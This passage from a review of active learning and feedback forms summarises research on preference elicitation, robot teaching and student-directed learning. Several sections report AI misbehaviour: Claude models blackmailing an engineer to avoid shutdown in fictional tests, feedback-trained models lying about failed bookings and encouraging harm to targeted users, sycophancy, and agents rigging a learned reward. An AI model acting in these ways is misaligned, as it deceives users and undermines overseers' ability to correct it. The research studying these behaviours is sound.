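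Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the same variance rule on real people's comparisons of summaries and found no benefit. Their learner chose 4,096 comparisons from a stored collection of about 93,000, each time taking the pair with the highest variance out of 16 drawn at random. Its reward model was no more accurate than one trained on random comparisons, and two other selection rules did no better. The networks' disagreement correlated only weakly with their errors, at 0.36 or less. Gleave and Irving suspected that the networks were too alike because they had all started from the same language model.

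Asghari and colleagues gave each network a fixed random component, which helps keep the networks different. Their learner could also pick from newly written answers instead of stored ones. The older result is therefore weak evidence against current methods, but it used choices by real people, unlike the newer experiments on selecting pairs.

The possible savings are large. Gleave and Irving assume that it takes five minutes to compare two summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work. At that rate, needing 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000 would save

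180,000 × 5 / 60 = 15,000 hours,

or about seven years of work.

### Informative questions and useful lessons

The pair that tells the learner most about people's preferences may not be the best one to train on. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected answers to the same requests from 30 language models and compared rules for choosing two of them. A large language model judged the answers in place of people. Melikidze and colleagues then trained a new model on each set of pairs, and separately trained a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, on four tests of the language model and one of the reward model:

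| Pair chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely to be best and one likely to be worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Answers from a large and a small model of one family, unjudged | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Training the language model on the most uncertain pairs of answers worked worse than training it on random pairs. Pairs with a large expected difference in quality worked far better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two clearly contrasting answers give a less noisy training signal than two similar ones.

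But the learner can often predict which answer will win such a contrast. The method in the last row of the table treats the larger model's answer as better without asking anyone. It trains the best language model of all, but also the worst reward model. A developer may therefore need few human judgements just to improve a model on common tasks, but still has to ask people in order to find out what they value.

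*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, asking about near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. But people are least reliable on near-ties and probably take longer to judge them. None of these studies timed real people, so they can't show which rule produces more learning per hour.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from letting the learner choose which pairs of answers it got feedback on. The learner first picked the requests on which its answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in its own estimate of quality. Each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs, but this was computer time and would delay people only if they had to wait for it. Choosing pairs with a large expected gap had helped in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, where the answers came from 30 different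 models. In this study all the answers came from the model being trained, which had at most seven billion parameters, so even the widest gap may have been small.

Choosing pairs did protect one fragile model when a safety-focused reward model judged the answers. Random pairs lowered its scores on general tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with wide variation between runs, while chosen pairs did not lower them. With a weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons while their general abilities fell sharply, an early sign of models learning to produce whatever their judge rates highly.

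The learner could also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select the comparison and the annotator together, because the same comparison can be informative when judged by one person but not by another. The expert and the novice who labelled Uspanteko differed in this way.

### When people explain their choices

People can name a fault in a written critique that would have to be guessed from a comparison, and for Yang and colleagues' robot arm, a critique took slightly less time than a comparison. But in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), only 13 of 26 participants explained any of their choices. A system that depends on voluntary explanations would have had no feedback from the other half.

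The same project suggests a way to combine the two forms. A simple formula uses a person's comparisons to estimate how much weight they give each consideration. A language model then reads their explanations and can overrule the formula if they mention an exception. In one version, the formula decides the clear cases, where it is very accurate, and the language model decides the close ones. Everyone contributes comparisons, and those who want to can add explanations.

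Users also criticise answers unprompted in their follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses these messages for training, which would take no extra work from the user. It tested the idea with simulated users who had fixed tastes, such as a preference for detailed, expert-level answers, and who were told to comment only on how well the answer suited those tastes. Real follow-ups are more ambiguous. "Make it shorter" might be a complaint about the answer, or the user might now need a version for a text message.

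A fair test of critiques against comparisons would give two groups of people equal time, train one model on each group's feedback, and measure which model served new users better. Neither project did this, so the main argument for critiques is still that people can express more with them.

### Cases, advice, principles and stories

The developer has the most freedom to choose the form of feedback, because it can turn one idea about good behaviour into many kinds of training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down.

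They began with the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude on thousands of similar situations in which it behaved well. They then tried other data, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the fictional tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, where Claude acts well | 30 million | 15% |
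| The same kind of cases, where Claude also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations where Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about test-like cases. It also generalised better, with the best overall score on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases mostly fixed the behaviour in the tests, which made the problem harder to detect without removing it elsewhere.

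Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a separate experiment, this training reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the constitution's content more reliably from the documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. The starting rates and amounts of data differed, so these results don't show whether documents or advice work better.

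They conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that a model should also learn the reasons for it. In the terms used for robots, the test-like cases are demonstrations, the documents are close to language feedback, and the advice and stories combine both.

The advice data also provides some evidence about critiques. Claude drafted each answer, checked it against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. For the test-like cases, the researchers had tried selecting good answers using scores from a model trained on preferences. This worked even less well than the data that left misbehaviour at 15%. But the two experiments used different situations, and the scoring model was poor at judging them, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that critiques work better than preferences.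 The critiques also came from Claude, which worked from principles that people had written.

The 28-fold saving in the experiments is in training tokens, not hours of labour. Language models generated the situations, answers, documents and stories. People wrote the constitution, designed the process and checked the results, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report how long that took. The advice data might have taken its designers longer to devise than the test-like cases.

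It is also hard to see how the learner could have requested the better data. If it had asked for help with the kind of situation it failed in, it would have got the test-like cases. The researchers found the better data by trying several kinds and checking the results in situations the training hadn't covered.

### Who stops whom

When people use a model for real work, its questions and their interruptions leave a record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses this record for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The paper divides the work into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds.

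On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These were its most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What it requested |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A comparison |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
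| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Language feedback |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Approval |

In at least 59% of the stops, Claude asked what the user wanted. Claude chose both when to stop and what form the feedback would take, most often a comparison. The user could still ignore the options and type something else.

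People interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because it was slow or doing too much in 17%. Only 5% of interruptions changed the user's request.

New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If the reasons were the same for both groups, people stopped Claude to correct or inform it in

5% × 0.32 = 1.6% of turns for new users, and

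9% × 0.32 = 2.9% of turns for experienced ones.

Counting interruptions leaves out corrections that users type in ordinary words after Claude has finished, such as "that's the wrong file."

Experienced users let Claude work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In practice, the user, as teacher, and Claude, as learner, share control of when feedback is given, and the balance changes as both improve.

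### What a record of use leaves out

These records show what people and agents did, but not what would have happened if someone else had made the choice. Claude asks more questions when a task is hard, and hard tasks fail more often anyway. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and that its questions help with both:

| Tasks | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, no question | 900 | 810 (90%) |
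| Easy, with a question | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Hard, no question | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Hard, with a question | 600 | 300 (50%) |

In this invented example, 75% of the tasks without a question succeeded overall, compared with 56% of those with one. The totals alone misleadingly suggest that the questions did harm, and sorting the tasks by difficulty corrects this. In Anthropic's records, however, Claude itself estimated the difficulty, and a task may be hard in ways that its estimate missed.

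The comparison between new and experienced users has a similar weakness. People who dislike supervising an agent may give up early, so those who remain could have been more inclined to interrupt from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder work, and that the default settings push new users towards approving every action. A later analysis by Anthropic covers many more users, with about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but an average of fewer than two sessions per person is too few to show how each user's habits change.

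Ratings add another distortion because they come only from people who click. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with an answer, but only 1% of satisfied users press a button, compared with 5% of dissatisfied ones. Then 0.9% of all users press thumbs up and 0.5% press thumbs down, so only about 64% of the ratings are positive. A developer who doesn't know the two click rates can't work out the true satisfaction rate. Corrections typed in the chat are skewed too, since they come from people who noticed a mistake and thought it worth fixing.

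A user's silence is also ambiguous, because a user who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied or may not have looked. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions accepted more faulty recommendations, which would appear as successes in a company's records. The researchers could detect this effect because they had planted the faults and had decided at random who got questions. A company could run a similar test by withholding a random share of its agent's questions, on tasks where a wrong guess is easy to undo, and then checking the finished work.

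## What a learner cannot ask about, and what it may gain by asking

A record of use contains only the questions that an agent asked. Learners that choose their own questions mostly ask about what they are unsure of, so they skip cases where they are confidently wrong. They also can't ask about things they have no way to represent. A learner may also gain more from some answers than others, if its later success is scored by the goal it has learned. Both problems are reasons not to let the learner alone choose the form of feedback, though teachers also have blind spots and interests.

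### A feature the robot doesn't have

The household robot that had information only about the rug and the lamp never asked about the sleeping dog. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested what happens when a robot like this keeps asking about the things it does have information about. Five hundred simulated teachers each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then answered ten comparison questions. Their preferences depended on the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball.

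The robot learned with DemPref, the fixed-order method that Fitzgerald and colleagues used as a baseline. When it had all three features, it did better than with the method Mehta and Losey propose. But when one feature was missing, it got worse as it received more comparisons, because it treated answers about the missing feature as answers about the other two.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot knows only about height, its owner cares only about the ball, and the robot assumes that the owner answers correctly 90% of the time. Each time the owner picks the higher route, the odds that they like height go up by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each time they pick the lower one, the odds go down by the same factor. If the higher route happens to be further from the ball in six comparisons out of ten, the odds become

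9⁶ / 9⁴ = 81 to 1,

and the robot is 99% sure of a preference that the owner doesn't have. Ten answers that have nothing to do with height split evenly only about a quarter of the time, so the robot will usually end up at least this confident. More answers tend to make it worse, since the typical gap between the two counts grows. And a learner that asks only where it is uncertain will now stop asking about height.

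Mehta and Losey avoid the problem by not giving the robot a list of features. Their robot makes slightly distorted copies of each route the person demonstrates and trains a neural network to score the person's route above the copies. It treats corrections in a similar way, and for comparisons it trains the network to score the chosen route above the rejected one. It trains three such networks and asks about pairs of routes on which the networks disagree. When DemPref's list was missing a feature, this robot did better than DemPref, and it learned more from comparisons it picked than from random ones.

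But when the programmer's list of features is right, a robot without the list has to learn from a few answers what the other robot was given at the start. In a separate test with demonstrations and corrections, Mehta and Losey's method did worse than both rival methods at carrying a cup upright when those methods had every relevant feature. Using a network also still leaves blind spots. If the robot's cameras don't register the ball, no network can learn to avoid it, and if all three networks make the same mistake, the robot has no reason to ask.

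### Searching instead of answering

A learner can also be able to represent a case and still be confident in the wrong answer. This happens easily when the cases that matter are rare. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) discusses software that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech, pornography or similar content. A program that has seen almost no hate speech tends to be confident that every page is harmless, so it uses its questions on harmless pages that look slightly odd.

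An alternative to this kind of questioning is guided learning, in which people search for examples of each category, for instance with a search engine. In a comparison on six collections of text, the program learned much faster on all six from equal numbers of objectionable and harmless pages than from the pages it classified with the least confidence. When only one page in 10,000 belonged to the rare category, neither the program's questions nor random sampling reliably found a single example in 10,000 tries. On a collection of newsgroup messages, the program's questions worked well at first and then stopped helping. The program had confidently classified whole groups of relevant messages as irrelevant, so it reached them only after it had used up the uncertain ones.

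Searching usually takes longer than labelling, so Attenberg and Provost varied its price. For the newsgroups, where about one message in 80 was relevant, the two methods gave equal value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In practice, their outsourced workers found several hundred objectionable pages at about twice the cost of labelling the same number. If one page in 1,000 is objectionable, finding 30 costs

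30 × 2 = 60 labels by searching, and

30 × 1,000 = 30,000 labels by reading random pages.

In the best arrangement, the program started with examples found by searching and switched to asking its own questions once further searching added little for its cost. At the break-even price, this reached high accuracy on the newsgroups at a far lower cost than either method alone.

These results probably overstate how well searchers would do, because Attenberg and Provost simulated the search by drawing at random from examples that already had labels. Real searchers find the obvious cases first, and each new one is likely to cost more as the obvious ones run out. On the other hand, the simulated searchers sometimes ran out of rare examples, which would seldom happen on the web.

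### Paying people to find confident errors

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked real people to look for a program's mistakes. They paid workers up to 50 cents for each web page that the program misclassified, with more for errors the program was more confident about. Other people, trained by the researchers, checked each submission.

| | Pages sampled across all confidence levels | Pages that workers submitted |
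|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: share misclassified | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content: share misclassified | 16% | 25% |

About a quarter of the errors workers found were severe, meaning that the program had been completely confident a page was harmless. The errors in the sample were mostly near misses. The errors workers found also had enough in common for a new model to learn to classify them, so they were not just oddities. The two methods had uncovered different weaknesses, since the new model did poorly on the sampled errors and a model trained on the sampled errors did poorly on those the workers found.

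Reading random pages would be a hopeless way to find such errors. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the program misses 5% of those, a person has to read

1 / (0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000 pages

to find one that it missed. Workers needed fewer than four submissions per error of any kind, but the researchers did not report how long people searched before they submitted a page, so the yield per hour is unknown.

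Language models have the same weakness when the learner picks the questions. Asghari and colleagues' learner shows people the pair of answers on which its 100 networks disagree most. If all the networks rank the wrong answer higher, they don't disagree, so the learner doesn't show anyone that pair.

People who test freely can notice what planned measurements miss. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk with the model and judge how it behaved, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released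 it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The testers sensed a problem but didn't identify it, and one case can't show how often such a feeling is a false alarm.

### Getting round a blind spot

The simplest remedy is to make the learner ask about some cases at random, however confident it is. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error is about three divided by the error rate. Assuming each check takes five seconds, a learner that is wrong in one case out of 100 needs 300 checks, which take 25 minutes. One that is wrong in one case out of 10,000 needs 30,000 checks, which take about 42 hours. Random checks can therefore catch common mistakes quickly, but people have to search for the rare ones.

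*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found that adding searches at the start gives a program the rare examples it needs without making it worse on new documents. But a developer still needs a random sample to estimate how often the program errs, because examples that someone searched for are a poor basis for that estimate.

A single good example from the teacher can also let the learner choose useful questions on its own. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) showed that a learner may need exponentially fewer answers if a person can also search for a first example or for a counterexample to the learner's current rule. If the owner of the vacuuming robot names one permitted moment, the robot can use binary search to find both ends of the permitted stretch with at most 12 questions instead of nearly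 96.

A learner has a harder time noticing that it lacks a concept. One warning sign is that a person's answers look random under every reward function on the learner's list, but a careless teacher's answers look the same. A learner that estimates the rationality coefficient, β, might decide that its owner is unreliable when the owner is answering consistently about the ball.

FERL, one of the methods that Mehta and Losey compared with theirs, handles a missing feature by asking the person to demonstrate it, for example by moving the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. In their test, FERL received ten such demonstrations per missing feature, on top of the 20 pieces of feedback that every method got, and still did worse than their network on all three tasks. A learner that understands language can ask a question that takes the person less effort to answer,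 such as "Is there anything else I should keep away from?", even when it has no particular doubt.

### When the answer decides the goal

The other objection concerns what the learner could gain from the answer. Usually, a system first learns a reward function and then acts on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does both at once and tries to score highly on whatever reward function it ends up with.

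In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent it asks. A child who has learned to want to be a banker gets 10 points for becoming one, while a child who has learned to want to be a doctor gets 1 point for becoming one. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it maximises its points by asking its mother. The child learns nothing by asking, because it already knew both answers, and only selects the goal that is easier to satisfy. It would ask its mother even if it lost a point by doing so, although asking its father would then have been one point better for a future banker and a future doctor alike.

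Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can push the expected result in one direction. It is unriggable if, from any point onwards,

Σ P(h | π) × R(h) is the same for every π,

where π is the agent's way of choosing its actions, h is a complete record of what it does and observes, P(h | π) is the chance of that record, and R(h) is the average of the reward functions it might have learned by the end, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, asking the mother makes the sum "banker" and asking the father makes it "doctor", so the process is riggable.

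An agent can exploit a process even if it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. White and black each still have an even chance of being the side it is rewarded for, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

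The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. For instance, if the parents always agree, the child gets the same answer from either one.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further away. An agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. An agent that hadn't asked anyone gave each career a weight of one half.

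| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Points by its own count | Points by the mother's answer | Points for an uninfluenceable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asked the father and did as he said | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
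| Always the same answer | Asked the father and did as he said | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent in the second row knows what answer it would get, so it avoids asking. To an observer, it would look like an agent that didn't want to bother anyone with questions.

The uninfluenceable agent in the last column aims for what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, whatever it actually does. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with an instruction to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about what the person would have written. This approach only works if someone defines terms like "asking" and "parent" correctly beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues also expect almost any process that people can adjust while the agent runs to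 be riggable, which is awkward because people want to be able to correct a robot.

The same reasoning applies to the form of feedback whenever different forms lead to different answers. Suppose an owner would demonstrate a detour round the rug, but would pick the quick route over it when shown two video clips filmed from a distance. A robot that scores itself by the rule it learns would choose to ask for the comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the choice of form can change the goal.

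Most of the learners in earlier sections have no such incentive. They choose questions by expected information gain, which doesn't reward convenient answers, and act on the result afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot learns and acts at the same time, but the person's reward function is fixed before the game begins, so a question can only reveal it, not change it. This protection fails if the robot's model of how the person answers is wrong.

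### Models that learned to win approval

Armstrong and colleagues' agents operated in a grid of twelve squares. The evidence from language models concerns a related problem, in which a model rewarded for approval during training learns to influence the people who give it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained model in rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted that support and rewarded the model for giving it.

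The model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded it. It identified those users from clues in their background and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed. Mixing safety data into the training improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to talk people out of travelling.

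The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward these things, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects a model during training, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, which makes them harder to target than users.

Real users have produced milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly on a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so this meant about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The same version scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Training too hard for hearts also led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye!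 Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation.

OpenAI thinks the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar cause. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is an informed guess, because the company had changed several things at once.

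Feedback isn't the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Most of it was there before the models learned from any comparisons. Learning from comparisons raised sycophancy in only four of nine measurements, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping a correct answer when the user objects is largely absent from models that have only learned to predict text, but present at every later stage. The two studies disagree about those earliest models, which are hard to test because they often don't give a coherent reply. Neither study tested training on live reactions like hearts and thumbs, so their results are compatible with what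 Meta and OpenAI saw.

Only the agents in the grid, and none of these language models, chose questions to get a convenient answer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, people accepted more faulty recommendations after an assistant had asked them two questions. This suggests how language models could begin to choose questions that way. An assistant rewarded in training for acceptance would learn to ask questions, even if it ignored the answers. A developer can reduce that risk by scoring each question on how much it improves the assistant's performance on decisions the person made independently.

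### The teacher's blind spots and interests

Letting the teacher choose doesn't remove these problems. Teachers often pick poor examples, and they can also pick a form of feedback that hides what they want. Mehta and Losey describe a person who can't reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short. That person could easily compare two routes that go all the way, but a teacher who is used to demonstrating may never think of switching. A robot that occasionally asks for a comparison could discover that the answers conflict with the demonstrations, as it could with Ghosal and colleagues' over-optimistic teacher.

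Teachers also act in their own interest. In an early version of *Beat the Machine*, workers earned the same bonus for any error they found in the program. They soon learned that harmless pages wrongly marked as hate speech were easier to find than hate speech the program had missed, so they submitted the harmless pages. Some sent in random pages and insisted the program was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues got the errors they wanted only after they split the job into separate tasks for the two kinds of error and tied the bonus to the program's confidence.

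Pay can distort the choice of form in the same way. Suppose a company pays its annotators ten cents for each piece of feedback and lets them choose the form. If a comparison takes 20 seconds and a demonstration takes four minutes, an annotator earns $18 an hour from comparisons and $1.50 an hour from demonstrations. Nearly everyone will choose comparisons, whatever the learner needs. Hourly pay removes that incentive, though annotators may still prefer whatever tires them least.

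Volunteers are unpaid, so money doesn't distort their choice, but they decide which answers get any feedback. The hearts in Meta's data clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People rarely gave a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such cases with little success, and relied instead on a separate safety score from expert annotators.

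People who search for a program's mistakes may also keep returning to the kinds of hate speech they already know. Attenberg and Provost suggest that the program steer them away from cases it already recognises and towards parts of the category that nobody has explored. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) show people rules that approximate how the program makes its confident predictions, and ask them to find cases that break those rules. People can see from the rules roughly what the program has learned, and they contribute knowledge of the world that it lacks.

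## Education research: students who choose and students who are guided

Researchers have studied who should direct learning for much longer in human students than in machines. The teacher in this research is an instructor or a tutoring program. Most experiments compare students who choose what to study, or when to get feedback, with students who have no choice. These experiments don't quite show whether the student or the teacher should choose, because the students without a choice often get random material or another student's selection instead of a teacher's.

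### One student chooses, another receives

Students who choose their own examples may learn more because the examples are better, or because choosing itself helps, for instance by keeping them alert. A yoked design separates these explanations. One student chooses, and the researchers record every choice and its result. A second student then gets the same sequence without choosing. Many experiments add a third group that gets random examples.

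Suppose the choosers score 85% on a test, their yoked partners 75%, and the students with random examples 70%. The choosers then lead the students with random examples by 15 points, of which 5 come from better examples (75 − 70) and 10 from having chosen them (85 − 75).

Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-directed learning*, advise caution about the second figure. Having no control may distract or bore the yoked student, who also has to catch up with each new example, while the chooser knows what is coming next.

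They are more interested in another complication, that the same examples may suit the chooser but not the partner. Suppose a chooser suspects that an object's size determines its category and tests objects that differ only in size. A partner who suspects that the angle matters learns little about angles from them. The measured benefit of choosing therefore includes the benefit of seeing examples that fit the chooser's current guess, which a teacher who knew what each student was thinking could also provide.

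### Sorting antennas

Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, had 180 students learn which of two channels a television antenna received. Each antenna was a circle with a line through it, and the circle's size and the line's angle varied. The channel depended on one of these features for half the students and on both for the other half. One group, the choosers, designed each antenna before seeing its channel. The other students saw either random antennas or a sequence that a chooser had designed. Everyone saw 128 labelled antennas and sorted 256 more without feedback.

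The choosers sorted more accurately than both other groups. With 30 students in each group, the reported test statistics correspond to these leads, in standard deviations:

| Rule | Choosers' lead over random examples | Choosers' lead over yoked partners |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| Both features combined | 0.67 | 1.10 |

These are large differences. A lead of 0.69 means the average chooser did better than about three-quarters of the students who got random examples. The yoked partners did no better than those students, so the chosen antennas seem to have had little value for anyone except the person who chose them.

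According to the theory of teaching, the most useful examples lie close to the boundary between the categories. Choosers who designed antennas near the boundary learned more, but their partners, who saw the same antennas, didn't benefit from them. For the one-feature rule, the partners who received the antennas closest to the boundary tended to do worst. A borderline case helps a student who already knows roughly where the boundary is, but two almost identical antennas with different channels may just confuse a student who doesn't.

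In a later experiment, reported in *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis again found that choosing helped with the one-feature rule, by 0.47 standard deviations over random examples. But with the combined rule, choosing gave no advantage, and people in both groups mostly sorted as if only one feature mattered.

MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the one-feature task with 52 people online and found a lead of 0.73 for the choosers. In a shorter version with 196 people, including yoked partners, the choosers did better than their partners, including with the combined rule, as in the 2010 experiment. The advantage of choosing is therefore fairly well established for simple rules of this kind and less certain for harder ones.

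Whether choice helps may also depend on age. *Word learning from a tablet app* (2020) reports that toddlers did better in the passive version, where they heard the names of objects that another child had picked. *No Evidence for Curiosity-Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* (2025) compared infants who chose with infants who were given either another infant's choices or random ones, and found no advantage for choosing. Very young children may not yet know which question would help them.

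### Rules that students don't think of

People who could design any antenna they liked failed to find the combined rule. Markant (2016), in *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning*, suspected that the rule hadn't occurred to them. The size of a circle and the angle of a line are hard to compare, so people test one or the other.

To check this, he gave 112 people either dials, which resembled the antennas, or rectangles. The height and width of a rectangle are easy to compare. Another 120 people learned how a fertilizer and a chemical affected a crop. Some of them saw the amounts in kilograms and litres, and others saw both as percentages. Everyone chose all 128 of their own examples, and these were their average scores:

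| What people could adjust | One feature matters | Both features matter |
|---|---|---|
| Radius and angle of a dial | 94% | 71% |
| Height and width of a rectangle | 81% | 88% |
| Kilograms and litres | 95% | 76% |
| Two percentages | 86% | 86% |

Rules about one feature are usually easier to learn than rules that combine two, but with rectangles the opposite was true. People readily noticed whether a rectangle was taller than it was wide, but many missed a rule about height alone. Even in the last round, more than a third of the people learning a one-feature rule about rectangles answered as if both features mattered, although they could have designed rectangles that would have exposed the mistake.

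Markant's experiments show that the freedom to ask anything is not enough for learners to find the right rule. The participants could see both features, unlike the household robot, which had no information about the sleeping dog, but they still didn't consider that rule. With a hint such as "only the height matters", they would presumably have needed dozens fewer examples. The experiments had no group that received examples from a teacher, so they don't show that a teacher would have done better.

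People also have habits that limit their questions. In *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis found that people prefer to decide between two possibilities at a time. A learner that maximises expected information gain would often ask a question that bears on all the possibilities at once. Comparing two at a time is slower, but it probably makes the answers easier to keep track of.

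Students also choose poorly when they order their own examples. Lu, Penney and Kang (2020) note in *Category similarity affects study choices in self-regulated learning* that mixing examples from different categories often helps students tell the categories apart, especially when they are similar. But students who plan their own study overwhelmingly study one category at a time.

### Examples first, then choices

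MacDonald and Frank also tested whether students should start by choosing examples or by receiving them. In their last experiment, 176 people each got 16 random antennas and designed 16 of their own, in one order or the other. Those who got the random antennas first were more accurate overall, designed more informative antennas, and spent less time on training.

People from the earlier experiments who designed antennas throughout the lesson were slightly more accurate than those who did so for only half of it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first group also took longer on each example. If time matters, it may be best to start with given examples and let the student choose later.

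The evidence for this order is weaker than it looks. People who started with random antennas had already seen 16 examples before they designed any, so we would expect them to design better ones than people starting from nothing. To show that receiving examples is good preparation, MacDonald and Frank would have had to compare these designs with the ones that people who chose throughout made in their second half. Their results do show that people's first choices tend to be poor. In the earlier experiments, people who designed more informative antennas did not clearly score higher until the second round.

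The given examples were also random. A teacher could have picked better ones, as people did in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment.

Some work on memorising facts favors a similar order. *The Synergy of Passive and Active Learning Modes in Adaptive Perceptual Learning* cites earlier research in which students learned more if they first saw the correct answers and then practised than if they did only one or the other. But "active" learning in that research means that students have to respond, and a program chose the schedule, so the result is little evidence about who should choose.

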